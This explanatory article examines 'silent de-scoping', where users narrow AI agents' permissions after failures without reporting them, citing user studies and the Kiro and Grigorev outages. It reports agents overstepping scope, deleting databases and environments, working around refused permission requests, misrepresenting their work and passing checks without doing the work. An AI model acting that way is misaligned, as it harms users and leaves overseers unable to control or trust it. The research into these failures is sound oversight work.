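# When users restrict AI agents without reporting failures (silent de-scoping)

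## What is silent de-scoping?

Silent de-scoping means restricting what an AI agent may do after it has behaved in an unwanted way, without reporting the behaviour to the agent's developer, an employer or a public database. An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. "Silent de-scoping" is a convenient label, not an established research term. Most of the evidence comes from related research on how people delegate tasks to agents, how they set permissions, and why failures go unreported.

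Suppose a developer keeps all her projects in one workspace folder. She asks a coding agent to update one of them and, to avoid repeated approval prompts, lets it edit anything in the workspace. The agent updates the project, then changes a second one that she never mentioned. She notices the next morning, restores the files from a saved copy and limits the agent to a single folder, without telling anyone what happened.

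The first half of this example is real. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about agent permissions and a survey of 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace when asking it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. The repair, the new limit and the user's silence about the failure are invented.

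Three outside parties might want to know about such a case:

- **The vendor**, the company that supplies the agent, may hold a record of the session. It would contain a series of file edits, all inside the folder she had opened up, and later sessions confined to a smaller folder. She sent no complaint, so nothing ties the two together.
- **Her employer** might see less. Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes logs that a company can switch on. They record accepted and rejected edits, but by default they omit the text of the user's prompts and the details of what each edit touched.
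- **A public incident database** would have no entry. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, drew on the two main collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which held 3,754 records between them in June 2026. Both catalogue publicly reported cases and link to the media reports behind them.

### Agents, permissions and scope

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues write that an agent usually has a large language model, a system prompt that defines its job, a memory, and a set of tools. If a user asks for a flight, the agent works out that it needs a travel-reservation tool and the traveller's name and date of birth, draws up a plan, and then books the flight by calling the tool with that data. A chatbot without tools could only give advice and leave the booking to the user.

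Permissions determine which of those steps the agent may take alone. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes the program check with the user first, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. Users also choose a permission mode. In manual mode, the program asks before actions such as running a test command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Another mode skips the prompts altogether.

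Scope is wider than permissions. It covers everything a user lets an agent do: the tasks it takes on, the data and tools it can use, and the actions it may take without asking. The agent in the illustrative case kept to its permissions but still overstepped, meaning it went beyond what its user had asked for or authorised. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and altered the README, the file that introduces a project. In cases like these, the software that enforces permissions has no violation to log.

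Wang and colleagues stress that how much an agent does between human checks depends on how it is deployed, not on the model alone. A user who dislikes what an agent did can therefore let it do less between checks without waiting for the vendor to change anything.

### Forms of de-scoping

The table lists responses roughly from mildest to strongest. The examples are illustrative. "Auto-approve" means any setting that lets an agent act without asking the user to approve each action.

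| Form | Example | Trace in the agent's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter written instructions | Adding "only touch the billing project" to a request | None in the permission settings, though the wording may survive in a prompt or instruction file |
| Closer checking | Reading every changed line before keeping it | None |
| Approval of each action | Leaving auto-approve, or deleting an allow rule | A changed mode or a missing rule |
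| Removed tools or data | Switching to read-only access, or disconnecting an email tool | A new rule or a missing connection; none if the user just moves the files elsewhere |
| Withheld task types | Doing all database work by hand | None; the requests stop coming |
| Abandonment | Moving to another product, or to none | None; activity falls away |

So users in the middle of the range leave the clearest traces. Someone who reads settings files would miss both the users who have become a little warier and those who have given up.

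Written instructions belong on the list, although the software doesn't enforce them. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that users hand over tasks in high-level, under-specified language, and a more exact request narrows what the agent has been asked to do. Claude Code enforces permission rules, but instructions in a prompt, or in the file of standing guidance that the model reads, only shape what the model tries to do. A user who writes "stay out of the other projects" has narrowed what she authorises without changing what the software allows. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public issue reports about three coding agents, and in five of them somebody had relied on a written instruction as though the software enforced it. One user told Google's Gemini CLI to leave recent files alone and to show a list of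 old ones before deleting them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, though a commenter pointed out that the unpunctuated request could be read another way.

A restriction in the settings can also be weaker than it looks. Yan describes a Gemini CLI user who wrote rules to block dangerous commands, including deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code project). The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice because the software did not apply the rules to shell commands. Anyone counting the restrictions in that user's settings would have overestimated how restricted the agent was.

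De-scoping is a change, so identifying it requires comparing an agent's permissions before and after. A single recorded reduction, such as turning off auto-approve or disconnecting a tool, counts as one downgrade. A narrow scope alone is not a sign of de-scoping, because some users set tight limits from the start. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 50.5% constrain agents before the agents start work, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. These users can keep an agent tightly limited for years without any incident having prompted the limits.

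The closest direct examples are in *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), which reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, agents with memory and tools. Nine of the ten regarded their companions as romantic partners. One woman cut her companion's permissions to read-only after it modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. Another lost patience with an agent that kept choosing the wrong tools despite correction, and began to use Claude less and GPT more. A third put her self-built system aside for a time. The paper does not report whether any of the three told a developer, so it is unclear whether they cut back silently. Interviews with ten people from one social media platform also cannot show how common this behavior is.

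### Three causes of the same act

Those three women reduced their agents' role for different reasons, and the reasons matter more than the reduction. One possible cause is misalignment, meaning that the agent's conduct departs from the user's instructions or intentions for some reason other than lack of ability. The companion that modified its owner's files is probably an example, although an agent that breaks its own messaging connection may just have made a mistake.

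Misalignment can occur even when the agent does the work well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants generally rated the output as successful but still regretted that the agent had acted without authorisation. The researchers call this combination "delegation regret". During a planning task, several students were surprised to find that the agent had written a schedule file to their directory without telling them. Regret was largely but not entirely separate from the agent's ability, since it was strongest in the email task, which also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks.

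An agent can also fail its user through lack of ability, for example by writing broken code, without exceeding its authority. The user may respond with the same downgrade. Researchers differ on whether to count such failures. Mittal and colleagues, who built a taxonomy of failures from 163,487 Reddit posts, included agents that exceeded the requested scope or falsely claimed to have completed an action, but excluded agents that merely failed to solve a coding problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a broader definition. They searched 20,574 coding sessions for departures from a developer's instructions or intentions, and 17.82% of the episodes they found involved faulty implementation, meaning code with errors of logic or syntax. Their totals for "misalignment" therefore include some incompetence and are not comparable with figures based on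 the narrower definition.

People also restrict agents for reasons other than failure. A team may run out of budget. An administrator can disable Claude Code's auto mode through settings that individual developers cannot override, and everyone who relied on it then has to work in another mode. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Wu and colleagues note that agents often violate this principle by design, because their builders give them unrestrained access to data and tools. An engineer who removes permissions to follow the principle can end up with the same settings as one who removes them after losing a folder. Users may also restrict agents for privacy. A traveller may prefer to type in a departure city than let an agent read it from the phone's GPS, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

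Real cases mix these causes. The companion owner put her system aside both because it no longer resembled the personality she had known and because other commitments left her little time for repairs. Even a clear departure from a user's wishes can start outside the model. Wu and colleagues distinguish between an untrustworthy tool that steers the model, a mistake by the model itself, and a user who simply disagrees with the agent's course of action. A lab would want to respond to each differently.

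The logs give little evidence of why a user restricted an agent. When the mode changes, Claude Code records the old mode, the new mode and a trigger, but the trigger is something like a keyboard shortcut or an automatic check, and Anthropic's guide lists no field for the user's reason. When a rule blocks an action in an interactive session, the log gives the source as "config" whether the rule came from the user's own settings or from company policy. To tell the possible causes of a restriction apart, an investigator needs evidence of what the agent did just before the change.

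### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that reductions in scope which follow an agent's behaviour carry information that reports lack. It can be put more exactly. Take only the users who filed no report. Let D stand for a downgrade and M for misaligned conduct by the agent shortly before it. The hypothesis then requires that

P(M | D, no report) > P(M | no D, no report).

Among users who reported no failures, those who restricted their agent are more likely to have encountered misalignment than those who did not.

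This is a modest claim. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 100 of the silent users who downgraded an agent had just seen it overstep, against 2 in 100 of the silent users who changed nothing. Nine in ten downgrades would have some other cause, but a recent overstep would still be five times as likely among the users who downgraded. A lab could use this signal to decide which sessions to examine first, but not to count misalignment incidents.

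The hypothesis could be false, or true but useless. If people who restrict an agent nearly always report the failure too, the remaining downgrades would add very little. Downgrades might also follow the news more closely than the agent's conduct. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Users also don't restrict an agent over a problem they never notice. In 16 of Yan's 30 episodes, the person became aware of the problem only after damage had occurred, and the sample includes only problems that somebody eventually noticed and wrote up.

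Existing datasets mostly can't settle the question because of how researchers assembled them. Yan worked from public complaints and acknowledges that these do not show unreported incidents. Tang and colleagues had much better evidence, the sessions themselves, but they counted a breakdown only where the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. They therefore excluded cases where a developer silently rejected the output or fixed the code by hand.

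## What do people change after an agent oversteps?

In the most detailed research on this question, the long-term change people mention most often after an AI agent fails is to the instructions they give it. They propose changing its permissions mainly when it has misjudged what it may do on its own. These findings rest on people's own accounts, some of which describe what they would do rather than what they did.

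Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described a failure, often more than one. They then used a language model to sort the 6,623 failures into MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without progress, wastes time or money, or stops too early |
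| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Breaks an explicit instruction or departs from the expected plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Gives a false account of its actions, tools, surroundings or sources |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Misjudges what it may do without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Flatters the user, gives way too easily or sounds too certain |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses data beyond the session |
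| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Passes a check without doing the real work |

Many of the oversteps are in the autonomy group, whose largest category is work outside the requested task (7.5% of all failures), followed by taking a consequential action without asking (4.2%). Others are in the adherence group. In one scenario the researchers based on real posts, a user told a coding agent to fix two errors and touch no other files, and the agent rewrote large parts of the project. The percentages are based on what people chose to write about, mostly in coding communities, so they aren't failure rates.

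In the second stage, in July and August 2026, 73 heavy users of agents each considered five of the categories. For each category, they read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words, and said whether the same thing had ever happened to them. They then rated, on five-point scales, how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again. Finally, they described their immediate repairs and any longer-term changes. This produced 365 sets of ratings, each with a written response.

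### Instructions, checks and permissions

Mittal and colleagues found that changes to instructions were the most common longer-term change, at 36%. The rest were permission changes, closer manual checking and a mix of other changes. Participants changed permissions mainly after autonomy failures, and checked more closely by hand after an agent had misreported its work or gamed a test.

One participant reported that after an agent exceeded its authority, they discarded everything it had done and made the fix by hand. They added no new permission settings, but they spelled out the limits of the task in later requests. They also stopped trusting the agent's summaries and inspected every change before committing it. The participant rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate such work again.

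The link between autonomy failures and permission changes is encouraging for the hypothesis because it suggests that a downgrade is a fairly specific reaction to an agent that does too much. But the "permission" label covers any change in an agent's tools or in what it may do without asking, including changes that give it more freedom. One of the six autonomy categories is asking for confirmation too often, and a user tired of needless questions would presumably loosen the settings. The researchers also spread the 23 categories evenly across participants, so autonomy failures made up about a quarter of the evaluations, compared with 15.7% of the failures on Reddit. The 36% would probably be different if failures were weighted by how often they occur.

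People who had only imagined a failure proposed permission changes more often than people who had experienced it. The experienced group tended to propose new instructions and more checking, which Mittal and colleagues attribute to pragmatism, because these users already had remedies that worked for them. But the two groups were largely thinking about different failures. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated security circumvention, where an agent bypasses a safety or security control, had experienced it, whereas 15 of 17 had encountered an agent that gave in to their opinion against the evidence. Tighter permissions are an obvious remedy for security circumvention, but they don't stop an agent from giving in to a user's opinion. The mix of failures could therefore explain part of the difference between the groups, and the researchers describe no adjustment for it when they compare remedies.

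The questions were also worded differently. Experienced users gave changes they "made, or would make", while the others gave changes they "might make". This is at least a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how they would restrict an agent after a hypothetical failure, because people may well report more downgrades in them than they would make after a real one.

### Willingness to delegate again

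Mittal and colleagues found that participants who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate similar tasks than those who thought the failure plausible but had never met it, by 0.87 points on the five-point scale. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the hypothesis that oversteps lead people to hand over less work, since experiencing a failure should then make people more reluctant to delegate. Participants who had experienced a failure also rated it as 0.60 points less serious. Both figures account for differences between participants and between categories.

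Perhaps users learn to cope, because someone who has seen an agent go into the wrong folder knows what the damage looks like and how to undo it. The experienced group did rate failures as easier to notice than did people who found them plausible but had not experienced them, and it favoured practical remedies. The researchers also cite earlier work on risky choices, in which people gave more weight to a risk they had read about than to the same risk learned from experience.

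Users who cope with a failure may still de-scope the agent. A user may be happy to delegate again precisely because the agent now works in one folder and asks before it deletes anything. The willingness result is therefore evidence mainly against the strongest reactions, such as abandoning the agent or withholding a whole type of task. It is much weaker evidence about whether users tighten their instructions or bring back approval prompts.

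The comparison is also flawed because experienced participants rated their own most recent case, which may have been trivial, while the others imagined the failure happening to them just after reading a scenario about it. Some scenarios were alarming, such as one in which an agent wiped a production database with a command that was not in its plan. A person whose own agent had only skipped a test would give a calmer rating. The questionnaire did distinguish people who had met a failure "once or twice" from those who had met it many times, so the data might show whether willingness grows with repeated experience, but the published comparison combines the two groups.

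### People who quit

The result could also reflect survivorship bias. If some users give up on agents after a bad failure, a sample of current users excludes them. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) illustrates this bias with a study of successful software startups that leaves out the companies that failed.

Mittal and colleagues recruited people who use agents often, because participants needed enough experience to judge the failures. Their average frequency of use was 4.73 on a scale where 5 means many times a day. People who had stopped using agents would have been unlikely to volunteer. The researchers invited 120 people, and 73 completed the study, taking a median of 42 minutes.

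Long questionnaires tend to select for keen users. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81.4% of people who finished a survey about AI chat assistants used them daily, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a sample full of heavy users doesn't necessarily distort ratings. But only 20 of the people who stopped partway had rated ChatGPT, too few to detect a moderate difference.

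A rough calculation shows how many missing people it would take to explain the willingness result. Suppose that everyone who quit would have given the lowest possible rating, 1, and that the experienced users who stayed averaged *m*. The quitters would erase the 0.87-point gap if their share of all experienced users, *q*, were

q = 0.87 / (m − 1).

Even if the remaining users had averaged a perfect 5, *q* would have to be about 22%. With a more ordinary average of, for illustration, 3.5, it would be about 35%. Quitting could therefore explain the gap by itself only if a substantial share of users left, perhaps a quarter or a third. Survivorship remains a possible explanation because nobody has measured how many people stop using an agent after a failure. A smaller loss could still contribute to the gap, along with the milder cases that experienced users were rating.

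Following the same people over time helps only if researchers can find out why some drop out. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 158 users answered a first questionnaire, 101 answered a second, and 95 answered both. The share of daily users rose from 57% to 61%. People may have come to rely on the tools more, or lighter users may have dropped out.

### First encounters and delegation regret

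Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying people who are new to agents, before anyone has had time to leave. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) gives a small example. Developers rated their desire to use AI at 4.5 before their first working day with Claude Code and at 3.75 after it. They complained about an unfamiliar terminal interface and missing access to their usual software, but they did not reject the agent. Their enthusiasm fell after a disappointing experience, the opposite of what the comparison among frequent users would suggest, but they were not reacting to an overstep.

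*Assistant or Actor?*, the student study behind the term "delegation regret", comes closer. In it, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages. All were familiar with chatbots but had little experience with agents that act. They completed five tasks in the same order and rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures after each task. The table gives the average ratings for three of these measures. "Wish for approval" means wanting the agent to ask before it acts.

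| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the message itself was adequate or good. The assignment check caused no such reaction, even though the researchers had classed it as the task with the highest stakes. In that task the agent only gave an answer, which the student could verify before submitting anything, whereas the email had already gone to someone else and could not be recalled.

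Whether the email was an overstep is debatable, because the task was to draft *and send* it. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still expected it to stop for a review. The students regretted the lack of a final confirmation. The schedule file is a clearer overstep because the agent wrote it unasked, and eight of the 20 students said it surprised them.

Afterwards, 9 of the 20 students said they would restrict the agent to low-risk personal tasks, and 7 said they would use it for many everyday tasks. None refused to use it again. These are intentions, and the students may have held some of them from the start, since 15 had said before the first task that they worried about security and unintended actions. The agent also ran on a study machine with invented documents and a test email account, so no student had to decide what it could do with a real inbox. The students most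 often asked for better previews (15) and stronger confirmation prompts (13).

If these students went on to use such an agent, they might require approval for outgoing email but not for file searches. This de-scoping would be limited to particular actions and easy to miss in a general measure of how much a person uses an agent.

### Limits set in advance, refusals and workarounds

Some restrictions that look like reactions to an agent overstepping were there from the beginning. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed works in a team that rules out certain directories and commands in advance. In the survey, 56.1% would never grant an agent root access, which gives full control of a machine, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything. Another interviewee said they would rather do justified deletions by hand. To an outsider, this looks like the user took the task away from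 the agent after an accident, but general caution would explain it just as well.

Of the practitioners surveyed, 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it is working when necessary. Practitioners can also refuse permission requests, but a refusal may achieve less than they intend. One interviewee was debugging with OpenAI's Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and turned down several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on with the work. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said.

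Salerno and colleagues note that the agent had not necessarily broken a rule. When an action is blocked, agents look for another way to do the task, and users often want them to. But the interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the limits. A refusal blocks only one action, though the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. The researchers recommend that vendors let users specify which they mean. Until then, a user who wants to exclude an approach may have to remove the agent's access to a tool or folder altogether. It is unknown whether this interviewee did so.

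Choosing to approve each action doesn't guarantee control either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of 35 first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The agent carried out 148 oversteps in this group, 133 of them after the participant approved the action when asked.

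These participants set their rules before they saw the agent overstep, so the experiment can't show how people tighten rules afterwards. It does show that "ask" can be a weak restriction. If a user switched an agent from automatic approval to asking each time, the settings would record a downgrade and the user would feel more careful, but they might still approve the next overstep.

Users also tend to loosen their control over agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after enough similar requests. If this is the usual pattern, a sudden tightening would be more informative, because it goes against the trend. The tighter control may also be short-lived, as the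 same fatigue sets in again.

### What users notice and remember

In Mittal and colleagues' user study, participants tended to rate the more severe of 23 failure categories as harder to spot. Spearman's rank correlation between severity and ease of spotting was −0.61, where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. Several of the severe, hard-to-spot categories are autonomy failures, including security circumvention and acting without permission. Security circumvention also discouraged people from delegating again more than the other categories did.

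These are perceptions, and nearly half came from people who had not experienced the failure in question. Someone who finds a failure frightening may assume it would be hard to see. If the pattern holds for real cases, downgrades will mostly follow the more visible oversteps, and users will change nothing after some of the more serious ones.

More failures go unreported because people don't recall them when asked. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked all 73 participants whether anything had gone wrong when they used an agent. Only 36 described a specific failure, and together they covered 14 of the 23 categories. How often people recalled a category was unrelated to how many recognised it from experience after reading about it (ρ = −0.06). The most extreme case was excessive flattery and apology, which 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced but nobody had mentioned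 unprompted.

The number of Reddit complaints about each category of failure was no better a guide to how many people had experienced it (ρ = 0.03). Agents giving way to the user against the evidence made up 1.4% of the failures on Reddit, but nearly everyone who rated that category had encountered it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the experience figures are rough, but they don't support the idea that the failures people complain about or remember most are the ones that happen most.

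An interviewer who asks people months later why they restricted an agent will probably get a partial answer. A dated record of the settings would help, but none of this research has one. Mittal and colleagues collected descriptions of changes but didn't check anyone's actual permissions. Salerno and colleagues also relied on self-reports. They drafted a survey question about unexpected agent behaviour but removed it after a trial because the fixed answers felt too restrictive, so their accounts of agents doing more than asked come only from the 18 interviews. The student sessions ended before anyone could change a setting on their own computer. Incident reports can't fill the gap, since Wang and colleagues found that the reports rarely document approval requirements or which actions an agent was allowed to take consistently enough to compare.

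None of these researchers asked whether people had reported the failure, so the evidence on what users change doesn't show whether they made those changes silently. The Reddit posts don't settle this either, because someone who complains on a forum may never have told the developer or an employer.

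## Why would someone restrict an agent without reporting the failure?

The main reason someone would restrict an agent without reporting the failure is probably that the restriction protects them immediately, while a report takes time and mostly helps other people. This is an inference, as are the other explanations below, which draw on economics, research on automation and drug safety, and a few public cases.

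### From failure to report

A failure leads to a report only if the user gets through five steps. She has to notice it, blame the agent, think it worth reporting, know where to report it, and accept the cost in time or embarrassment. The chance of a report is the product of the chances at each step:

P(report) = P(notice) × P(blame) × P(worth it) × P(know where) × P(accept cost),

where each probability after the first applies only to people who got through the steps before it. With invented figures, if 60% got through each step, fewer than 8% of failures would lead to a report (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078), even though no single step stops most people.

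Failures can be hard to notice, and users tend to rate the more severe ones as harder to spot. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says people come to rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing its code. An executive at CodeRabbit, a code review company, describes code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's system and would have brought down its database. That was a failure of ability rather than an overstep, but a user who has stopped reading the changes would miss either one.

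Restricting an agent takes fewer steps than reporting a failure. The user only has to notice that something went wrong and think that narrower access would help. She doesn't have to blame the agent. Someone who concludes "I should never have opened up the whole workspace" will close it again and see nothing to report except her own carelessness. Self-blame therefore prevents reports, and it may well encourage restrictions.

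Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who blamed himself in this way. Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent destroyed the live site, including a database that held years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation couldn't distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff. He later wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent and had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. Grigorev wrote publicly about the episode and spoke to *Fortune*, but an engineer who also blamed himself and disliked publicity could have put the checks back and told nobody.

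### The Kiro outage and the question of blame

People can dispute the blame for a failure even after a company has investigated it. In February 2026, Amazon and the *Financial Times* publicly disagreed about an outage involving Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes, uses and sells.

According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that, according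 to the newspaper, the AI tools had operator-level permissions and peer review was not yet mandatory.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It described the disruption as extremely limited, affecting one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

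The accounts of the December outage conflict less than the argument over them suggests. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper also reported the broad permissions. The permissions and the agent's behavior probably both mattered. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role, and a more cautious agent might have left it alone despite the broad permissions. Kiro could have overstepped even if the permissions were misconfigured, but whether it did depends on what the engineer asked for, which neither account includes.

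Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to prefer its explanation. It also had a legitimate engineering reason, because correcting a role is much easier than making an agent's judgement reliable. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how close they were to the event.

Afterwards Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. Peer review would restrain both an agent that deletes too readily and an engineer with too much access, so someone who saw only the new rule could not tell which problem Amazon had in mind.

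Amazon both developed and used the agent, and it knew what had happened, so this case is not an example of silent de-scoping. But if Amazon recorded the cause internally as a misconfigured role, as it did in its public statement, a later search of its records for agent failures could miss the event. Amazon also said it had received no customer inquiries. That is some evidence that the impact was small, although customers who found a spending dashboard unavailable may have just come back later.

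A month later, a similar argument arose over a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The deletion may have corrected an error or spared the company embarrassment.

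In this case, even whether there was a restriction is disputed. Roytburg cites CNBC's report that a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, but Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

### Exit, voice and narrower permissions

Even a user who blames the agent still has to decide whether to tell anyone. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of that decision in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Dissatisfied customers can leave (exit) or complain to try to get things improved (voice), and loyalty makes it harder for them to leave.

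Hirschman (1980), in a follow-up essay also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, recalls why he thought voice (complaining) was usually at a disadvantage to exit (leaving). Customers normally give up nothing by leaving unless they are loyal, while complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money. People also hope to benefit from others' complaints. Writing about public policy, he observes that people who seem apathetic often care strongly but expect someone else to act.

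Users face the same temptation not to report an agent's failure. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to write and leads to a fix that saves each of 1,000 users two minutes. The report saves users 2,000 minutes in total, but the person who wrote it saves only two. She could remove the agent's access to a folder in less time than it takes to find the reporting form, and she would get all of the benefit.

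Vendors learn far more from complaints than from customers who leave silently. Hirschman contrasts the "rich and detailed" information in complaints, which he calls voice, with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". He thought this mattered most where producers don't yet know how to do the job well. His example was day care for small children, where demand had grown faster than knowledge of how to provide it. Agents are plausibly in the same position today. Vendors may not even learn that customers are unhappy if those customers move between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, because each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The same could happen among coding agents.

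Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't fit cleanly into either of Hirschman's categories, exit or voice. The user stays, and probably pays for the same subscription, so the vendor doesn't lose a customer. She doesn't complain to the vendor either. She may describe the problem with the detail that Hirschman valued in voice, for example by writing "never edit the other projects" in an instruction file, but she writes it for the agent, and the people at the vendor who could improve the product may never read it.

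This middle option may also make complaints less likely. Hirschman came to think he had underestimated the cost of leaving. A firm that has spent time and money training a specialised supplier would have to spend both again if it switched, so it has more reason to stay and complain. A user who has written instruction files and connected a dozen tools has made a similar investment, which should give her the same reason to complain. But unlike the firm, she can keep everything she has built and take away one permission.

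Workplace usage targets can also discourage people from abandoning a tool. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Under a target like that, engineers might have to explain why they gave up the tool, but they would still count as users if they kept it for harmless jobs. There is no evidence that Amazon's engineers did this.

Hirschman's categories may be too coarse to test any of this. In *Exit, voice and loyalty*, Dowding, John and colleagues (2000) reviewed the work that followed Hirschman's book and found the results somewhat disappointing. They argued that researchers need to distinguish different aspects of exit and of voice before they can derive testable hypotheses. For agents, that would mean at least treating a removed permission, a withheld task and a cancelled subscription as separate outcomes.

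In the follow-up essay, Hirschman also gave a reason to expect people to speak up. He thought buyers would leave over an unattractive car but complain about safety problems, because some people find it rewarding to act in the public interest. Misalignment is a safety problem, so users may report it more readily than ordinary bugs. The thousands of Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues found suggest that plenty of people are willing to describe failures in public.

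Someone whose agent changed a few files in a private project may see this as a nuisance rather than a public danger, especially after restoring the files. If Hirschman is right, silence should be most common after small oversteps that are quick to repair. The agent's developer would still want to hear about them, because an agent that ignores a boundary in a hobby project might also ignore one when handling hospital records.

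### Disuse of automation

Research on automation offers another way to look at the restriction. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much, as Grigorev thought he had, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. They described false alarms as a common cause of disuse. If the danger is rare and the designers have not allowed for that, most alarms will be false, and people stop paying attention to them.

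Other researchers use "disuse" more strictly, for cases in which the person would have done better to rely on the machine. By that standard, only some de-scoping is disuse. Suppose auto-approve saves a developer 20 minutes a week, or about 1,040 minutes a year, and leads to one serious overstep a year. If the damage takes ten hours (600 minutes) to repair, switching auto-approve off would be disuse. If it takes 20 hours (1,200 minutes), switching it off is the better choice. The developer has probably seen only one overstep and doesn't know how often to expect another, so she could easily get this wrong in either direction.

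An overcautious restriction can still be informative, because the user may be responding to a real overstep. False alarms are a bigger problem for the hypothesis that downgrades are evidence of misalignment. If the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode kept blocking harmless actions, an irritated user might go back to approving each action by hand. The settings would show a downgrade even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

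Disuse explains why people restrict a machine but not why they would leave its failure unreported. Medicine is a better comparison for evidence on why failures go unreported.

### Under-reporting of drug reactions

A doctor whose patient reacts badly to a drug can help that patient at once by no longer prescribing it, while reporting the reaction mostly helps other doctors' patients. Researchers have measured how often reactions go unreported by searching intensively for them in hospitals and general practices and checking how many had reached the voluntary reporting system.

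Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected studies that gave a numerical estimate of under-reporting, whatever their method or setting. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* reports that they found 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates with a median of 94% of reactions unreported. The middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. Hospitals and general practices did not differ significantly.

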